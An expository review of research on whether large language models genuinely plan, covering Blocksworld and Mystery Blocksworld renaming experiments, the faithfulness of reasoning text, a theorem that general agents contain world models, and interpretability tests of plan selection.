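Kambhampati and colleagues divide planning into knowing the available actions, their preconditions and effects, and the usual recipes, and assembling this knowledge into a sequence that still works when the steps interfere with each other. A language model's wedding plan can look excellent because nobody executes it line by line, but in Blocksworld a sensible step at the wrong moment ruins the plan. They found that models guessed working plans more often when the rules were relaxed so that actions no longer interfered with each other.

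They also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model can't be working out the answer to every question, because it takes about the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether a statement follows from some axioms in first-order logic. No procedure can settle every such question in a fixed time, and some searches never end, but the model answers as quickly as it would answer anything else.

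This argument is convincing for one-word answers, but a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and the number varies with the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that writing out steps in effect changes the prompt. That may be so, but the total computation is no longer fixed, and a user cares about what the model achieves when it can write out its steps.

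*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could learn a planning procedure from worked examples. The prompts included Blocksworld solutions with the reasoning spelled out, at several levels of detail. A model that had learned the procedure should have been able to apply it to larger problems, but the examples helped meaningfully only on the narrowest classes of problem. Both models predate reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

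### Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known evidence for retrieval comes from Mystery Blocksworld, the version of the puzzle with misleading names.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up x | Attack x |
| Put down x | Succumb x |
| Stack x on y | Overcome x from y |
| Unstack x from y | Feast x from y |
| x is on y | x craves y |
| x is clear | Province x |
| x is on the table | Planet x |
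| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds x | Pain x |

The prompt states every precondition and effect in the new words, so it contains all the information needed to solve the problem. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, but Kambhampati and colleagues' results on 600 problems show that it greatly affected the language models of 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Misleading names, one solved example |
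|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 0% | 2.5% |

Claude 3 Opus went from solving 356 problems to solving none. This drop is hard to explain if the model was deriving its plans only from the stated rules.

When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview in 2024, it solved 98% of the problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings as names. Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names, was already public by then, so familiarity with it may have helped o1-preview on those problems. Even 37.3% was far above what earlier models had managed, but o1-preview's performance still depended heavily on the names.

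### What a change of names tests

A model can fail a disguised problem because it can't plan or because it misreads the rules. Several experiments suggest that misreading accounts for a good part of the failures.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens, a quarter at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of 40 problems with the ordinary names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. It always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from badly formed actions and from actions whose preconditions didn't hold. The sample was small, and no problem needed more than ten actions. Still, a model that only looked up plans by their familiar wording should not have solved 16 problems without any of that wording.

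At the other extreme, Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the names that would most disrupt planning. They trained a small Llama model to invent names, rewarding it when a DeepSeek reasoning model failed to plan with them. A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. The table shows success rates in Blocksworld and in a simple grid world where an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door.

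| Model and task | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names chosen to cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, door | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to infer each name's meaning from the task description. It recovered most of the meanings, even for names it had failed to plan with, and it planned well when the description used its translations. The model could therefore extract what it needed from the rules, but it often failed to do so while also planning.

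Another of their results suggests that the difficulty lies in reading the problem. In LLMFP, the language model encodes the task as an optimisation problem and writes code to solve it, so a program does the search. On the door task, DeepSeek-R1's success with this method fell from 98% with ordinary names to 3% with the worst ones. Names don't affect the search, so the model must have encoded the problem wrongly. Low scores on disguised problems, such as the zeros on Mystery Blocksworld, are therefore weaker evidence about planning than they appear.

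### Competition problems in disguise

Corrêa and colleagues also tested the models on their 360 competition problems with every name replaced by a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, three fewer than the best classical planner. GPT-4.1, which had solved 20 problems with ordinary names, solved none.

Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognized the domain despite the random strings. When the rules described pushing boxes on a grid, for example, it concluded that the puzzle was Sokoban. It consistently identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never the other four (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner). The table shows the total number of problems solved in each group, calculated from Corrêa and colleagues' results by domain, with ordinary names first and random strings second.

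| Model | All 360 problems | Four domains Gemini recognised | Four domains it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of seven problems in each group. In the recognised domains, it lost seven in Floortile, three in Blocksworld and one in Sokoban, but gained four in Transport. In the others, it lost four in Childsnack and one in each of the remaining three.

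Gemini's score fell at least as much on the domains it recognised as on the others, so recognition was probably not the main thing keeping its score up. The unrecognised domains are more informative. Gemini could draw on anything it had memorised about Childsnack or Spanner when they had ordinary names. It never identified these domains once the names were replaced with random strings, yet its total on them fell by only 5%. Memorised material that depends on identifying the domain therefore can't have contributed much to its score on them.

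Despite the equal losses, recognition may have helped Gemini, which might otherwise have lost many more problems in Blocksworld and Sokoban. No experiment has tested this, but the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 make it plausible. In the domains that Gemini recognised, GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved problems and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76%, compared with 17% and 24% in the other domains. Corrêa and colleagues looked for recognition only in Gemini's reasoning. If the other two models recognised these domains less often, their losses may indicate how much recognition helped Gemini. But these domains may simply be harder to follow without names.

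Gemini could also have used a remembered method without naming the domain it came from. Each model had one attempt per problem, so a difference of a few problems may be chance. For example, Gemini's score on Transport rose by four with random strings, which are unlikely to have made the problems easier.

### Does reasoning text mean what it says?

Kambhampati's group has since extended its argument to reasoning models. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), the group accepts that writing text before the answer improves performance, but denies that users can read that text as a record of how the model found its answer. In its view, training on automatically checked answers moves the outside checker's work into training and produces a model that guesses better. The group speculates that the intermediate text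 acts like an addition to the prompt that raises the probability of a correct answer, regardless of what the text means to a human reader.

Their main evidence comes from mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of an A* search through it, and a correct path. A* is a classical algorithm that always picks the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining to explore next. A program can replay such a log and check every step.

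For one group of models, the logs were swapped between mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but had the log of a search through a different maze.

| Training data | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid log |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths and correct logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and swapped logs | 83.3% | 0% |

Training on search logs from the wrong maze helped as much as training on correct ones. Models trained on the wrong logs can't have found their paths by carrying out the written search, because that search had nothing to do with the maze. Swapping only some of the logs led to lower accuracy than swapping all or none of them, which suggests that consistency in the training text matters more than its meaning.

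Further reinforcement learning weakened the link between text and answer even more. On a second type of maze, it raised the success rate of a model trained on correct logs from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. Text length was also a poor guide to difficulty. On a grid with no walls between start and goal, a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote until it reached its length limit.

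These results show that reasoning text can help even when its apparent meaning plays no part, but they are weaker evidence that it usually works this way. Models trained on swapped logs learned to treat the log as irrelevant to the answer, whereas a model trained on correct logs may well use them. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, but the same objection applies. The content of the text does seem to matter in prompted models, since Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected far more of its Blocksworld plans when it was instructed to write out each state.

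An example in the paper by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues can support either answer. In it, DeepSeek-R1 writes pages of rambling text about a Mystery Blocksworld problem and, towards the end, settles on four actions: feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a. In ordinary terms, it takes d off c, puts d down, picks up c and stacks it on a. It then goes through the plan, checking preconditions and listing what each action changes. This is action-conditional prediction written out in full, using action names that don't hint at what the actions do. But the model may have settled on the plan before the check, in which case the check made no difference.

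Other researchers have found passages in reasoning text that look like reflection or backtracking, and have linked them to correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that these analyses are mostly qualitative, and that a model trained on human writing would produce phrases such as "wait a minute" anyway. They object to users trusting an answer because the text above it sounds reasonable, but they don't rule out that the text helps the model in ways further research could explain.

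### Remembered methods and real search

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "retrieval", which could mean recalling a whole plan, a method for a type of problem, or the action that usually comes next. Corrêa and colleagues' problems were new, so Gemini can't have recalled whole plans for them. In Blocksworld it did recall a method, the recipe from the first section that starts by putting every block on the table. But it still had to apply that method to an arrangement it had never seen and keep track of the blocks for hundreds of actions.

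Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini's reasoning combines domain-specific methods with general problem-solving. On this intermediate view, a language model works somewhat like an experienced person who recognises the type of problem, starts from a known method, and searches where the method leaves a choice open. When random strings replace the names in Sokoban, even recognising the game requires working out what the actions do.

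This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. If it is right, models should struggle where a familiar method is wrong, and there are signs that they do. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. All the models tested, including o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did much better on the original puzzles than on the trivial versions. Some wrong answers reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly.

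Models can also fail at the search itself. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to solve sliding-tile puzzles by choosing from a list of valid moves, so they could not break the rules. None solved any puzzles. Most got stuck in loops, while GPT-5 mini usually kept making valid moves until it reached the 50-move limit. The models could track progress only by their previous move, which must have made loops harder to avoid.

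*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) shows a similar gap in newer agents that play visual puzzle games. Giving an agent a card explaining the rules raised the share of rules it could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels it completed only from 50% to 60%. In 7 of the 16 sessions where the agent could eventually state every rule, it still left levels unsolved. Knowing what one move does is evidently much easier than foreseeing what a series of moves will rule out later.

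### Valid plans, represented consequences and selected plans

The claim that language models plan combines three narrower claims that need different evidence. The first is that they produce valid plans. The second is that their internal activity contains information about the consequences of actions. The third is that this information determines which plan they produce, so that a different predicted consequence would lead to a different plan.

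There is no longer serious doubt that the strongest models can produce valid plans, at least when the prompt contains the complete rules. In this sense, Kambhampati and colleagues' 2024 statement that language models can't plan by themselves is false.

There is also direct evidence that models represent the consequences of actions, although it comes mostly from small or specially trained models. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined models trained on valid action sequences. A simple classifier could use their internal activity to identify valid actions and some facts about the state. Sometimes it could identify valid actions even though the model's output probabilities didn't distinguish them from invalid ones. Models represented the environment better when their training data covered more of its states, for example through random walks.

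Such a classifier can't show that the model uses the information to select its plan, as Rosen's criterion for an anticipatory system would require.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is good at a wide range of goals must contain a world model. Their agent takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening the fridge, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem applies to agents whose chance of achieving each goal with at most n subgoals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

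Under these conditions, the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability, and the agent will press it ten times. It can first turn left to aim for at most k openings, or right to aim for more than k. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and of at most three is 65%, so the agent turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. Somebody who sees only the turns can infer that about three presses in ten open the door. Repeating this for every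 state, action and result recovers the whole transition function without looking inside the agent.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose actions at random. The environment must have a finite number of states, its rules must stay the same, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent doesn't need precise knowledge of rare transitions, and no world model can be recovered from an agent that is good only at immediate goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

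Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. The extension to partial observation is limited because its goals refer to the true state. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without noticing, and acting at random after the first choice is an optimal strategy. Cifuentes points out that an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden environment if its goals referred only to what it observes, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

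The theorem concerns whether an agent represents consequences. As Richens and colleagues note, it does not establish whether the agent uses those representations to select its plans. For example, the theorem applies to an enormous table that lists the best action for every state and goal. A world model could be recovered from this table, even though looking up an entry involves no planning.

It is also uncertain how far the theorem applies to language models. It requires some success on every goal that the proof uses, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of Corrêa and colleagues' problems. The prompt in those tests also stated the rules, so being able to recover them from the model's choices would not be surprising.

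### Changing one effect

A better test of selection would change one effect of one action, keep all the names, and check whether the plan changes where it should. We can adapt the three-block problem from the first section by adding a fourth block, D, which stands on the table with nothing on it. As before, C starts on A, and the goal is A on B and B on C.

Suppose "put down" no longer makes a block clear. Once the hand puts C on the table, nothing can go on top of C and the hand can't pick it up again. The usual method of first putting every block on the table now fails. Another six-action plan, which differs from the usual one only in its second action, still works: unstack C from A, stack C on D, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

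A model that retrieves the usual plan would put C on the table, while one that selects its plan by predicted consequences would put C on D. The plan with D also works under the ordinary rules, so the test has to compare how often the model chooses it before and after the rule change. The test also needs a control in which the altered effect doesn't affect the problem, to check that the model isn't just reacting to an unusual rule.

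The researcher should also ask the model what follows from putting down C. If it answers correctly but still puts C on the table in its plan, it represents the consequence without using it. If it answers wrongly, it has misread the rule, and the plan provides little evidence about how it selects actions.

Published experiments come close to this test but don't quite match it. The altered puzzles changed the question rather than what an action does. *Code over Words* (2026) studies games whose rules can change during play, and calls the tendency to fall back on usual meanings "semantic inertia". Its training examples include pairs of identical grids with contradictory rules, which is the kind of contrast the test needs. But these examples train a language model to write the rules as Python code, and a classical planner, not the language model, then chooses the actions.

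Researchers have tested selection more directly by editing internal representations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network trained by trial and error to play Sokoban. The researchers located the network's internal plan for where it and the boxes would move, then replaced it with a worse one. The network followed the worse plan, which is good evidence that the internal plan controls its moves. However, the network is not a language model.

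The clearest results in language models concern planned words. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) took models writing rhyming couplets and copied internal activity from a run with one rhyme into a run with another, which could redirect the model to the first rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) strengthened the internal features for a planned word. This often made the model produce the word, but was less successful at making it choose the matching "a" or "an" beforehand. These models prepare for a word before they reach it, and the preparation affects what they write, but choosing a rhyme is much simpler than comparing the consequences of several actions.

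An attempt to do the same with an agent's actions was less successful. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), internal activity during the reasoning text predicted fairly well how settled the agent's choice of action was. Changing that activity, or replacing it with activity from a case where the agent preferred a different action, didn't reliably change what the agent did. The researchers edited only some layers and directions, so they caution that the representation may still affect the action.

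*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) supports that caution. It discusses a small network trained on the board game Othello, which builds and uses its representation of the board across several layers. Editing one layer had some effect on the network's predictions, but editing several worked better. In the four-block example, the edit would target the model's representation of whether C is clear after the hand puts it on the table. If that edit alone made the written plan put C on D instead of on the table, the model would be using the predicted consequence to select its plan.
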